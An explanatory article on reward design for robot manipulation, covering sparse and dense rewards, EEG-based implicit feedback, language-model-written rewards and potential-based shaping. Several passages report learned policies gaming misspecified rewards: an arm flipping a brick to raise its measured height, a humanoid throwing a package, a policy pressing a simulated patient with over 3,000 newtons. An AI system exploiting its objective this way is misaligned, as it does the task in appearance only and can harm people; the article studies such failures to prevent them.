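# Implicit Human Feedback and Engineered Dense Rewards in Robot Manipulation

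## What a reward tells a robot arm

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a person or a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behavior so that high rewards become more common. In manipulation, where a robot arm has to grasp and move objects, the reward is the main way to specify the task. A program can check whether the task is finished and give a reward of zero until then. An engineer can write a formula that scores every movement. The reward can also come from the reactions of a person watching the arm, including reactions they never meant as instruction, such as a frown or a brief change in the brain's electrical activity.

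*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) uses a simulated Kinova Gen2 robot arm at a cluttered table. The arm must pick up a red can and set it down at a marked spot without hitting the four objects in the way: a lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle and some bread.

The robot's controller works in short steps. The *state* is everything about the situation at one step that affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, the positions of the can and the obstacles, and whether the gripper is holding anything. An *action* is the command sent to the joints and gripper at that step. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network whose numerical weights change as the robot learns. After each action, the arm and the objects move into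 a new state, and the robot receives a reward.

The reward at a single step is a poor guide to what the arm should do. Swinging the can wide of the cereal box earns nothing at that moment, but it lets the arm deliver the can forty steps later. Learning algorithms therefore aim for the largest *return*, the sum of the rewards over one attempt, usually giving later rewards less weight. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, write the sum as Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for the state and action at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.37 if it arrives after 100 steps and as 0.13 after 200, so delivering the can quickly earns a larger return than delivering it slowly. After 1,000 steps the same reward counts as 0.00004, so success that far away adds almost nothing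 to the return.

### Three rewards for one can

The simplest choice is a *completion reward*, also called a sparse reward: 1 when the can stands on the mark, 0 at every other step. Kim and colleagues add a penalty for collisions between the gripper and the obstacles. A completion reward requires very little advance knowledge. The designer doesn't need to know a route, only how to recognize a finished job, either by comparing two sets of coordinates in a simulation or by using a camera or sensor on a real table. Akinola and colleagues add that a completion reward, when it works, is unlikely to produce strange behavior, which makes sense because the arm gets no reward for intermediate steps.

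A reward given only for finishing the task is hard to learn from. A learning algorithm improves a policy by making actions that led to a high return more likely and actions that led to a low return less likely. An untrained arm moves more or less at random. Suppose it had a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding at each of four steps: closing its gripper on the can, lifting the can without dropping it, getting it past the obstacles, and releasing it over the mark. (These odds are invented and probably generous.) It would finish once in 160,000 attempts, and every other attempt would return exactly zero. An attempt that came within a centimeter of the mark would score the same as one that never reached the can, so the algorithm would have no basis for preferring either. Collision penalties would make some returns differ, but they would mainly teach the arm to stay away from the obstacles altogether,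 because that is the surest way to get zero, the best return available to an arm that never finishes.

A *dense reward* gives the arm a useful score at every step. For the can, an engineer might set the reward to minus the distance from gripper to can until the arm has grasped it, and then to minus the distance from can to mark. Even a failed attempt then shows which movements helped. But the engineer has to know where everything is at every step and the order of the parts of the job, and this formula contains a mistake. When the gripper closes on the can, the reward drops from nearly zero to minus the can's distance from the mark. Hovering beside the can forever therefore yields more reward than picking it up, unless a bonus for the grasp or for finishing makes up the difference. Akinola and colleagues describe designing such rewards as a laborious, iterative process that takes expert knowledge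 "and some art".

A reward based on distance can also mislead the arm when something is in the way. If the cereal box stands between the can and the mark, the reward rises as the arm pushes the can toward the box and can fall as the arm goes around it. An engineer who knows a way around can reward the arm for staying close to an *expert path*, a trajectory fixed in advance as the good one. (The formula must also reward progress along the path, or an arm that never left the starting point would score perfectly.) Kim and colleagues use a dense reward of this type. It keeps the completion reward and the collision penalties and adds reward according to how closely the arm's movement matches an optimal path. Adding reward on top of the task's own is called *shaping*, and only some forms of it are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

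An expert path requires a person or a planning program to solve the task for a particular arrangement of objects before the robot begins. If the bottle is moved, the path may run straight through it. Expert paths can also be used to evaluate policies. Kim and colleagues score every trained policy partly by its alignment with a predefined expert path, whichever reward the policy learned from.

With a judgment-based reward nobody writes down a route. A person watches the arm, and the reaction to each movement becomes a number. Let p be the estimated probability that the watcher saw the latest action as an error. Kim and colleagues turn this into a reward of 1 − p and combine it with the rewards for success and collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a centered version that is easier to read:

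total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The task reward covers success and collisions, and α sets how much the watcher's reaction counts. With α = 0.2, an action that the watcher very probably saw as wrong (p = 0.9) lowers the reward by 0.08, an action that looked fine (p = 0.2) raises it by 0.06, and a reading of p = 0.5, which carries no information, adds nothing. The 1 − p formula adds a constant 0.5 to every reading before weighting, including the uninformative one. This constant doesn't change which policy is best if every attempt lasts equally long, but if the attempt ends as soon as the can is down, it rewards the arm for delaying.

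The watcher needs only some idea of how the job ought to look. But training a program to estimate p still requires advance knowledge, because the program learns from labeled examples and someone must know which actions were errors. Akinola and colleagues, who worked with a robot that drives around a room, got their labels from a search algorithm that computes the best action at each step. They note that a human expert could supply labels where no script can. The labeled task can, however, be easier than the one the robot has to learn.

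### Done, route and manner

A completion reward specifies only what counts as done. An arm that passes within a millimeter of the bottle earns the same reward as one that stays well clear of it. Distance formulas and expert paths describe how to reach the goal, but not necessarily how a person would prefer the arm to move. An arm can follow a good route in a way that makes everyone at the table nervous.

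In the can-carrying study, Kim and colleagues say that people typically prefer an arm to keep some clearance from nearby objects, even when the path becomes longer or slower. This premise is plausible, but they do not measure it. If it is true, the shortest collision-free path gets the arm to the mark but not in the way people want, and a reward for following that path would train the arm to move in a way the watcher dislikes. An expert path can also reflect the preference, but only if whoever drew it had clearance in mind.

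An engineer could also add clearance to the formula, for example as a penalty for coming within five centimeters of anything. The engineer would have to know beforehand that people care about clearance and how much they want, and five centimeters may be more than necessary around a lemon but too little around a full glass.

A person's judgment can in principle cover all of this without anyone spelling it out, which is most of its appeal. But the algorithm receives that judgment as a single number. A watcher who winces as the gripper nears the bottle may think the arm is going the wrong way, is going the right way but passing too close to the bottle, or is about to drop the can. The algorithm receives the same high p in each case. If it can tell these cases apart at all, it does so from many reactions in many states.

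### Feedback on purpose and feedback by accident

*Explicit feedback* is a judgment that a person gives deliberately, such as a button press, a rating, or a choice between two video clips. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that the person has anyway and that a program treats as a judgment. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a household robot, whose owner might rate its cleaning from 1 to 5 in an app or might grimace while watching it. The rating can be used as a reward with little or no change, but a statistical model, which can be wrong, must first convert the grimace into a value.

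Metz and colleagues define "implicit" more broadly than this. They include gestures and spoken remarks, which people often make on purpose, and they treat intention as a separate dimension, with facial expressions and brain responses as examples of unintended feedback. A robot that learns from brain signals uses this unintended kind.

The main argument for implicit feedback is that giving explicit feedback is tiring. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, call it "very demanding and tiresome" for a person to generate explicit feedback continuously, as pressing a button after each of a thousand small arm movements probably would be. Implicit feedback is also easier to attach to the movement that caused it, because a brain response follows the action closely, whereas a button press comes after a delay, when the arm is already doing something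 else.

Implicit feedback still requires a person to sit and watch the robot. Akinola and colleagues had their robot act only once every 1.5 seconds, so that they could match each brain response to a single action and give the watcher time to assess it. At that pace, an attempt of 1,000 steps takes 25 minutes to watch.

### Reading an error from the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp and a reference electrode. A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect this way. *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation* explains that tens of thousands of neurons, lying parallel to one another, must be active together to produce a signal that reaches the scalp, where it is on the order of millionths of a volt. EEG can follow changes from one millisecond to the next but can locate them only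 to within 10 to 20 millimeters, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*. This is acceptable for judging a robot, because whether something happened in the brain just after the arm moved matters more than exactly where it happened. Eye movements also leave electrical traces in the recording, which is a constant concern when the watcher's eyes are following a moving arm.

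An *error-related potential* (ErrP) is a brief change in this activity when a person notices an error. People produce it involuntarily and without training. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) describe the pattern that researchers found in the early 1990s when people made mistakes in quick choice tasks. A negative peak appears toward the front and center of the head about 80 milliseconds after the error, followed by a larger positive wave further back, between 200 and 500 milliseconds. Related responses appear when people learn that they did badly, when a device misreads their command, and when they watch somebody or something else make a mistake. A person who watches the arm knock over the bottle produces this last kind, called an *observation* ErrP.

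Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, note that ErrPs tend to be smaller in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it. They also report growing evidence that ErrPs occur when an outcome differs from the expected one. This complicates using ErrPs as a reward, because surprise and disapproval are different. Someone who has seen the arm skim the bottle twenty times may no longer be surprised but still dislike it as much as ever.

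The waves in published diagrams are averages over many errors, but a learning robot needs a reading for each action. A *decoder* provides this reading. It is a trained classifier that turns a short stretch of recorded brain activity into the probability p. To build one, researchers record the brain activity of people watching actions already known to be right or wrong, cut the recording into segments aligned with each action, filter out as much noise as they can, and fit the classifier to the labels. Decoders misread many single responses, so p is always noisy.

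### Using one judgment many times

If a person has to judge each step, it matters how often the algorithm can use that judgment. On-policy algorithms can use it only briefly, because they estimate how to improve the policy from what the current policy does, and old attempts no longer reflect the policy after it changes. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic* that several common on-policy algorithms need new samples for every update. When a person provides the feedback, they must therefore watch new attempts for every update.

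Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a *replay buffer*. Each entry holds a state, the action the robot took, the reward it received and the state that followed. Haarnoja and colleagues' Soft Actor-Critic uses these entries to train a *critic*, a network that estimates how much return to expect after a given action in a given state. For each stored step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate toward the recorded reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state under the current policy. This calculation is valid whichever policy took the step, so a movement from the first hour of training is still useful in the tenth. The algorithm then shifts the *actor*, the policy itself, toward actions that the critic rates highly. "Soft" refers to a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, which keeps the policy from settling too early on one behavior.

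Kim and colleagues chose Soft Actor-Critic for the can task partly because it can reuse steps that carry an EEG-based reward. A single reaction to the gripper passing the bottle can then contribute to many updates without anyone watching the movement again. This assumes that the person would judge the movement the same way a second time. If they are lenient early in training and stricter later, the lenient scores stay in the buffer. Reuse also doesn't help if the reward is given only for completing the task and the robot has never completed it, because even a hundred thousand stored zeros give the critic no basis for rating one action above another.

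## Hand-written dense rewards that paid for the wrong movement

Completion rewards are hard to learn from, so engineers usually write a dense reward instead. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) did this in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, for a simulated Jaco arm that had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. They published each term of the final reward formula and described what the arm did under versions that failed.

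### Stacking one brick on another

The policy controlled nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. An attempt lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. At each step the arm received the reward for the most advanced stage it had reached:

| Stage | Reward per step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers away from the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer | Bring the hand to the brick |
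| Fingers inside a small box around the brick | 0.125 | Mark the end of the approach |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick nears its place on the second one | Lift the brick, then carry it |
| Bricks stacked | 1 | Finish the task |

The rising parts of the reward use the formula 1 − tanh²(w × distance), which equals 1 at zero distance and falls toward 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by the constant w. No stage gives less than the one before it, so the reward avoids the drop that made grasping the can unattractive in the earlier example. The attempt also continues after the bricks are stacked, and the arm receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step.

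Earlier versions failed in at least three ways. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to learn a grip that was useless for stacking. In another, the arm held the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In the third, the arm flipped the brick over without lifting it, because the formula measured the brick's height from the wrong point, which DeepMind (2020) identifies as the bottom face. Turning the brick upside down put that face on top and so increased the measured height.

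Popov and colleagues don't say which change fixed which failure, but the final reward terms suggest what they changed. The grasp test uses a height that, they say, the brick can reach only if the arm is holding it. The term that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 makes carrying the brick toward its destination more rewarding than just holding it, which should also favor grips that let the arm get there.

Popov and colleagues then trained ten policies under each of four rewards, starting each policy from different random weights. With the completion reward alone, the arm made no progress. Adding 0.25 for lifting the brick taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding another 0.125 for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it learned nothing beyond that. Only the full formula, with its smoothly rising terms, led to stacking. Learning the whole task took fewer than 10 million steps, which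 would be under ten hours on 16 robots working in parallel. A trained stacking policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

Popov and colleagues also succeeded without shaping. They started attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack, and every run succeeded within a million steps using only the completion reward. But this method requires a controller or a person who can already do the task. The shaped reward required only a description of the task's stages and the positions of the bricks. Those positions are readily available in simulation, but measuring them in a real laboratory takes extra equipment.

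### When hovering beats finishing

In the brick task, the reward continued after success. Many simulated tasks instead end on success, and a dense reward can then make finishing earn less than continuing.

Suppose the arm is holding the can 1 cm from its mark with 160 steps left. The reward at each step is 1 − d/50, where d is the can's distance from the mark in centimeters, so it is 0.98 at the current position and 1 on the mark. Setting the can down adds a bonus of 10 and ends the attempt.

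The arm receives a total reward of 1 + 10 = 11 if it finishes now and 160 × 0.98 = 156.8 if it hovers until time runs out. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of hovering to about 78, still seven times the value of finishing.

A larger bonus can fix this, but it has to be more than 97. If the bonus is B, waiting one more step earns 0.98, and discounting shrinks the final reward of 1 + B by 1%, so finishing at once is best only if 0.01 × (1 + B) is greater than 0.98. With a bonus of 90, the best plan is to hover until the last step and then put the can down, provided that the policy can observe how much time is left. Without discounting, no bonus would make finishing at once the best plan.

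Continuing to give the reward after success, as Popov and colleagues did, works better. Finishing now then earns 160 even without a bonus, while hovering earns 156.8. Another option is to subtract the distance at each step instead of rewarding closeness, so that the arm loses 0.02 per step while it hovers and stops losing when it finishes. But any other way of ending the attempt also stops the loss. If knocking over the bottle ends the attempt, an arm far from the mark may score highest by hitting the bottle, unless the collision penalty is high enough.

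*SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on training spacecraft to dock, proves the general point that a craft does better by staying outside the goal if reaching it ends the reward and the craft can collect reward nearby. Continuing the reward at the goal is not always enough to fix this. With the paper's reward weights, hovering gave 99% as much reward per step as being docked, so docking should have been better. But the training method reduced all later reward whenever the craft broke a speed limit near the dock, and by the paper's calculation this made hovering better again. The can's margin of 2% is almost as narrow, so a small penalty for passing close to the bottle beside the mark could reverse it.

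Rewards that accumulate over time can also make a robot hurry. *Into My Arms* (2026), which trains a robot to carry objects and people, first rewarded precise placement at every step. The robot rushed to the goal to collect this reward for longer, and placed things less precisely as a result. The researchers instead rewarded the change in closeness to the goal since the previous step. These changes add up to the net improvement over an attempt, however long the robot takes. The robot could also earn a reward for returning to its resting posture while pushing the object aside on its way back, so the researchers had to switch that reward off whenever the object wasn't at the goal.

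### A wrong optimum, a trap and a narrow fit

In the can example, the reward has a *wrong optimum*, meaning the behavior with the highest return isn't the one the designer intended. With a misspecified reward like this, a better learning algorithm only finds the unwanted behavior more reliably.

The arm that wouldn't let go of its brick had probably run into a *local trap*. In such a trap, the intended behavior still has the highest return, but learning stalls at another behavior because small changes to it lower the return. Popov and colleagues don't give the reward values of the version that failed, but the final values show how this can happen. With 100 steps left, holding the brick at 0.25 per step earns 25. Suppose that lowering it takes five steps without reward. A successful placement then earns 95, and a failed one, where the arm drops the brick for good, earns nothing. Trying to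 stack is better on average only if the arm succeeds more than about 26% of the time (25/95). An arm that succeeds 10% of the time earns less on average by trying, so the algorithm pushes it back toward holding the brick, and it never gets the practice it needs.

Popov and colleagues eased this problem by starting some attempts near the end of the task, with the brick already in the gripper. A reward of 0.25 for lifting and 1 for stacking was then enough for some policies to learn the whole task. When every attempt began from the ordinary starting position, policies trained with the same reward learned only to grasp.

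A reward can also have a *narrow fit*, meaning that its optimal policy produces the intended behavior and a particular algorithm learns that policy well, but another algorithm, or the same algorithm with different settings, doesn't.

An engineer can check whether the reward formula or the search is at fault by scripting the intended movement, or guiding the arm through it by hand, and adding up the reward it would earn. If the learned behavior earns more than the intended movement, the formula is wrong. If it earns less, the formula may be fine and the search has failed. Training with other algorithms will then show whether the problem is specific to one of them.

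### Thirty experts and four numbers

People who know reinforcement learning write rewards whose optimal behavior is wrong, even for very simple tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 participants an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. All had research experience or advanced coursework in the field, and 17 were PhD students. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four numbers: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

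A reward of 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues then used value iteration, a planning method, to calculate the best policy for each submitted reward, so that any failure would come from the reward and not the learning. The rewards led to the right behavior 83% of the time when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

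Participant P25 gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty, reasoning that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step without eating. This is the same mistake as with the hovering can. Most participants (83%) ranked how good each situation was by itself, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still gave that state 0.5, and the resulting reward function failed when the food was far away.

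Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had also "overfit" it to their algorithm or settings. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if another reward that the same person had tried did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required difference was 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 attempts, an average of only four steps per 200-step attempt. The comparison also ignored the algorithm settings that the participant had chosen. The 68% is therefore the share of participants who passed over a reward that would have worked better with at least one of the algorithms. The difference was sometimes very large. P20 abandoned a reward that produced 138,092 fed steps with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that produced 1,031.

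Booth and colleagues got cleaner evidence from separate experiments without participants, in which they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the agent's estimates, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.11 with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, but that result is harder to interpret because a different discount factor can also change which policy is best.

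This result comes from a grid world rather than a robot arm, and an engineer on a real project has more than an hour. But the participants had only four numbers to get right, and a reward formula for an arm has many more. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by the same researchers, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### One benchmark, two sets of rewards

A narrow fit can also mislead people who compare algorithms. Meta-World is a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or moving an object to a goal. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that new dense rewards (V2) had replaced the original ones (V1) without clear documentation, and that researchers had kept comparing results across the two versions. V1 adapted one pick-and-place formula to all the tasks, and its reward for the pick-and-place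 task itself reached about 1,200 per step. V2 used mostly separate formulas and kept every reward between 0 and 10.

McLean and colleagues retrained several algorithms on both versions. For three algorithms that each learn ten tasks at once, the success rates in percent were:

| Algorithm | Earlier published comparison | Retrained on V1 | Retrained on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
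| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization outperforms MOORE when both learn from the same rewards, by 10 points on V1 and by less than 2 on V2. MOORE leads by 17 points in the published comparison because its figure came from the easier V2 rewards, while the figure for Soft Modularization came from V1.

The reward version can also affect a comparison when every algorithm uses the same one. Two algorithms that learn to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, MAML and RL², performed about equally well on V2, but RL² fell far behind on V1. RL² takes the raw reward as one of its inputs, and McLean and colleagues think the enormous V1 values probably disrupted it.

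### The case for writing them anyway

Some V1 rewards never produced a policy with a high success rate, however well an algorithm optimized them. With the V2 rewards, PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks within 20 million steps. The designers had revised the formulas until PPO could learn from them. Such tuning can fit a reward too narrowly to one algorithm, but here it seems to have made the tasks easier for others too. McLean and colleagues found that all the multi-task algorithms they tested, which build on Soft Actor-Critic, also did better on V2.

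Engineers can also correct individual terms in a written formula, which they can't do with a neural network trained on human judgments. If an arm flips a brick over instead of lifting it, they can look for the term that measures height. They can also plot an expert path to see whether it runs too close to the bottle. The V2 rewards combine separate conditions about positions, such as whether the gripper has reached an object. Each condition has a value between 0 and 1, and once it reaches 1 it has no further effect on the reward. When PPO couldn't learn a task, the designers added a condition and tried again.

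But someone has to notice the fault first. A grip that presses slightly too hard is harder to spot on video than a flipped brick. Most participants in the grid-world study overlooked an error in four numbers they had chosen themselves.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of the work of writing dense rewards. In Eureka, a method introduced in 2023, a language model writes several rewards as code, an algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful reward using statistics from training. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested Eureka with GPT-5 on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its rewards led to much higher success rates than the dense rewards people wrote for the same tasks. Engineers can still inspect Eureka's rewards because they are readable code.

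However, the old faults recur. Lee and colleagues also wanted a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target, but under Eureka's reward the robot threw the package. Eureka learns from success rates and other numbers, and by those measures a throw that reaches the target is as good as a push. *Reward Design Agent* therefore adds a model that watches videos of the robot and describes what went wrong, and its humanoid did push the package. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with a simulated four-legged robot that was meant to canter. With Eureka's reward, the robot scored 0.8% on a measure of how often its footfalls matched a canter. With their own method, which also uses video, it scored 70.5%.

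*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards that all passed the automatic checks, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. That spread depends partly on the learning algorithm. The researchers chose a modest PPO setup because a stronger learner solves several of these tasks with almost any reasonable reward. Better algorithms may therefore make local traps and narrow fits less common, but they can't fix a reward whose optimum is the wrong behavior.

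Some rewards written by people also gave high scores to the wrong movements. One policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. In two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted one robot to hop backward and another to rock in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the benchmark's reward formula was at fault.

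The raters were two of the researchers. The problem was much smaller in Meta-World's simple arm tasks, where their judgments of whether the robot had completed the task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores. The correlation fell to 0.36 on patient-care tasks, where success can depend on contact forces that the video doesn't show.

Video feedback of the kind Lee and colleagues use has the same limitation. Claude Opus 5 also judged the videos, and its ratings of the best policies, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. The researchers recommend giving a judge like this the measurements it can't get from the images, such as the robot's speed in tasks about speed.

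## Dense guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

A dense reward can make hovering next to the goal worth more than reaching it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one way of calculating the extra reward prevents this. The engineer scores each situation the robot can be in and rewards changes in that score, weighted in a particular way. The policy that was best without the extra reward is then still best, even if the scores are crude or wrong.

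Some robotics researchers now take this score from a *progress model*, a neural network that estimates from camera images how much of a task is done. It replaces the formula that an engineer would otherwise write for each task, like the staged reward for stacking bricks. According to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), early models in this area learned from demonstrations, the order of events and images of the goal.

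### How Robo-Dopamine scores progress

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to score how far a movement advances a task or sets it back, as a percentage from −100 to +100. The model takes in a text description of the task, pictures of the starting and finished states, and camera views from before and after the movement.

The training data came from about 3,400 hours of video covering more than 350 everyday tasks. Around 60% of the raw frames show real robots, 26% show human hands filmed from the person's own viewpoint, and the rest come from simulation. People marked the boundaries between subtasks in each successful recording. The researchers then sampled the same number of frames from every subtask and numbered them in order, so frame i of M has progress i/M. A two-second subtask therefore adds as much progress as a twenty-second one.

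The percentage is relative to the remaining progress for a gain and to the progress so far for a loss. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half of the remaining 0.4, so it scores +50%. Falling from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the progress so far, so it scores −50%. This keeps the running total between 0 and 1 however many predictions the program chains together. Errors can still build up along the chain, so the program averages the running total with two direct comparisons, one with the starting state and one with the finished state. These two comparisons tend to disagree in scenes unlike the training data, and an optional check gives an estimate less weight when they do.

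Tan and colleagues adapt the model to a new task with one human demonstration. The same network supplies the dense guidance and determines when the task counts as finished. Once estimated progress reaches 0.95, the robot receives a completion reward of 1 without human confirmation.

In a separate test, the model sorted 180 recorded attempts at stacking, folding and desk clearing into successes, partial successes and failures. It was right 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one. That test used a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, so it doesn't measure how often a robot in training receives the completion reward by mistake.

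### Why the extra reward cancels out

In the theorem, the score of a state s is its *potential*, written Φ(s). Robo-Dopamine uses estimated progress as the potential. When an action takes the robot from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. With discounting, step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ). The next step subtracts γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) again. Every potential in the middle of the attempt cancels in this way, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

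total extra reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began.

Suppose progress goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, and the third step finishes the task, with γ = 0.98. The first two steps receive rewards of 0.49 and 0.382. The last receives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, because the finished state has zero potential. With discounting, the sum is 0.49 + 0.374 − 0.864 = 0. The sum is also 0 for an attempt that goes from 0 to 0.2, back to 0.1, up to 0.6 and then to the finish. In both cases the last step cancels the earlier rewards, so only the completion reward distinguishes one attempt from another.

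The same cancellation applies from any point in an attempt. Whatever the robot does from state s onward, the remaining extra reward adds up to −Φ(s). This lowers the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

The extra reward still helps with learning, because the algorithm has to learn these totals from experience. An untrained critic's value estimates don't yet reflect that lifting the block will eventually lead to success, but the reward of 0.49 for lifting it arrives immediately. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms the extra reward has the same effect on every update as starting the value estimates at Φ instead of at zero. The potential is, in effect, a first guess at how promising each state is, which experience then corrects.

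The guarantee holds only if the task's own reward stays in place, the shaping uses the learning algorithm's discount factor, and the potential describes the robot's situation, not the action it is about to take. Robo-Dopamine's score also depends on earlier frames, but the terms in the sum still cancel as long as the score for each moment doesn't change later.

The end of an attempt needs the most care. The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* assumes the attempt continues forever, so that γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, but real attempts stop. If one stops after 50 steps at a progress of 0.9 and the program keeps that potential, the term is still 0.33, compared with 0.36 for completing the task at that step. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving terminal states a potential of zero. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead sets the extra reward to zero on the last step, including when time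 runs out, so the robot keeps the potential it had just before the end and the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on their paper, describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. It earned reward for moving toward its goal and lost none for moving away, so it earned more reward with every lap. With a potential, the total extra reward is the same whether or not the bicycle circles first.

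### Paying for raw progress

The obvious alternative is to reward progress directly, as Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 0.98, this differs from the potential-based reward by only 2% of the new state's progress:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is the potential-based reward, which can't change the best policy. The last term can change that policy because it gives a reward at every step for being in a state where progress is high.

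Suppose the arm holds a block just above its pegs, at a progress of 0.9, and stays there. The raw progress reward is 0 per step because progress doesn't change. The potential-based reward is 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.018 per step, which penalizes waiting. The raw version cancels this penalty by adding 0.018 per step. If the arm waits forever, these additions have a discounted total of 0.9, almost as much as the completion reward.

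This matters most when the last step is risky. Suppose trying to insert the block either finishes the task or drops the block and leaves progress at 0.3 for the rest of the attempt. With raw progress as the reward, success gains 0.1 and failure loses 0.6, so trying is worthwhile only if it works more than 86% of the time. Adding a completion reward of 1 lowers that threshold to 35%. With the completion reward alone, or with potential-based shaping added to it, trying is better than waiting if there is any chance of success. If practice could raise the arm's success rate above 86%, waiting is a local optimum under the raw reward, and learning can get stuck there. If the task is too unpredictable for any policy to exceed that rate, waiting is the best policy under that reward.

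Tan and colleagues call this problem the "semantic trap" and argue that raw progress rewards a robot for stagnating instead of finishing. Their claim is too strong when finishing is safe, because going from 0.9 to 1 still earns 0.1 and waiting earns nothing, but insertion is rarely safe for a robot that is still learning. On three real-robot tasks, their full method succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 41.3% for a version without the potential-based form, because the robot reached nearly finished states and stayed there. They don't specify which reward replaced the potential-based one or whether the completion reward remained, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

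Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, deliberately use raw progress. Their model predicts how many steps remain until the goal, and the reward is the drop in that prediction after each action. They split the reward into the same two terms and consider the additional one useful because it keeps the policy near states from which the demonstrators did well. On a tabletop task with natural-language instructions, practice with this reward raised success from 45% to 75% with only 10% more robot time. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it to 60%.

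*Grana* (2026) continues the practice, rewarding discounted differences in raw progress when it trains a policy from recorded attempts. A policy that learns only from recordings can't explore to find new places to wait, but the reward still favors actions that bring early progress over those that lead to an earlier finish.

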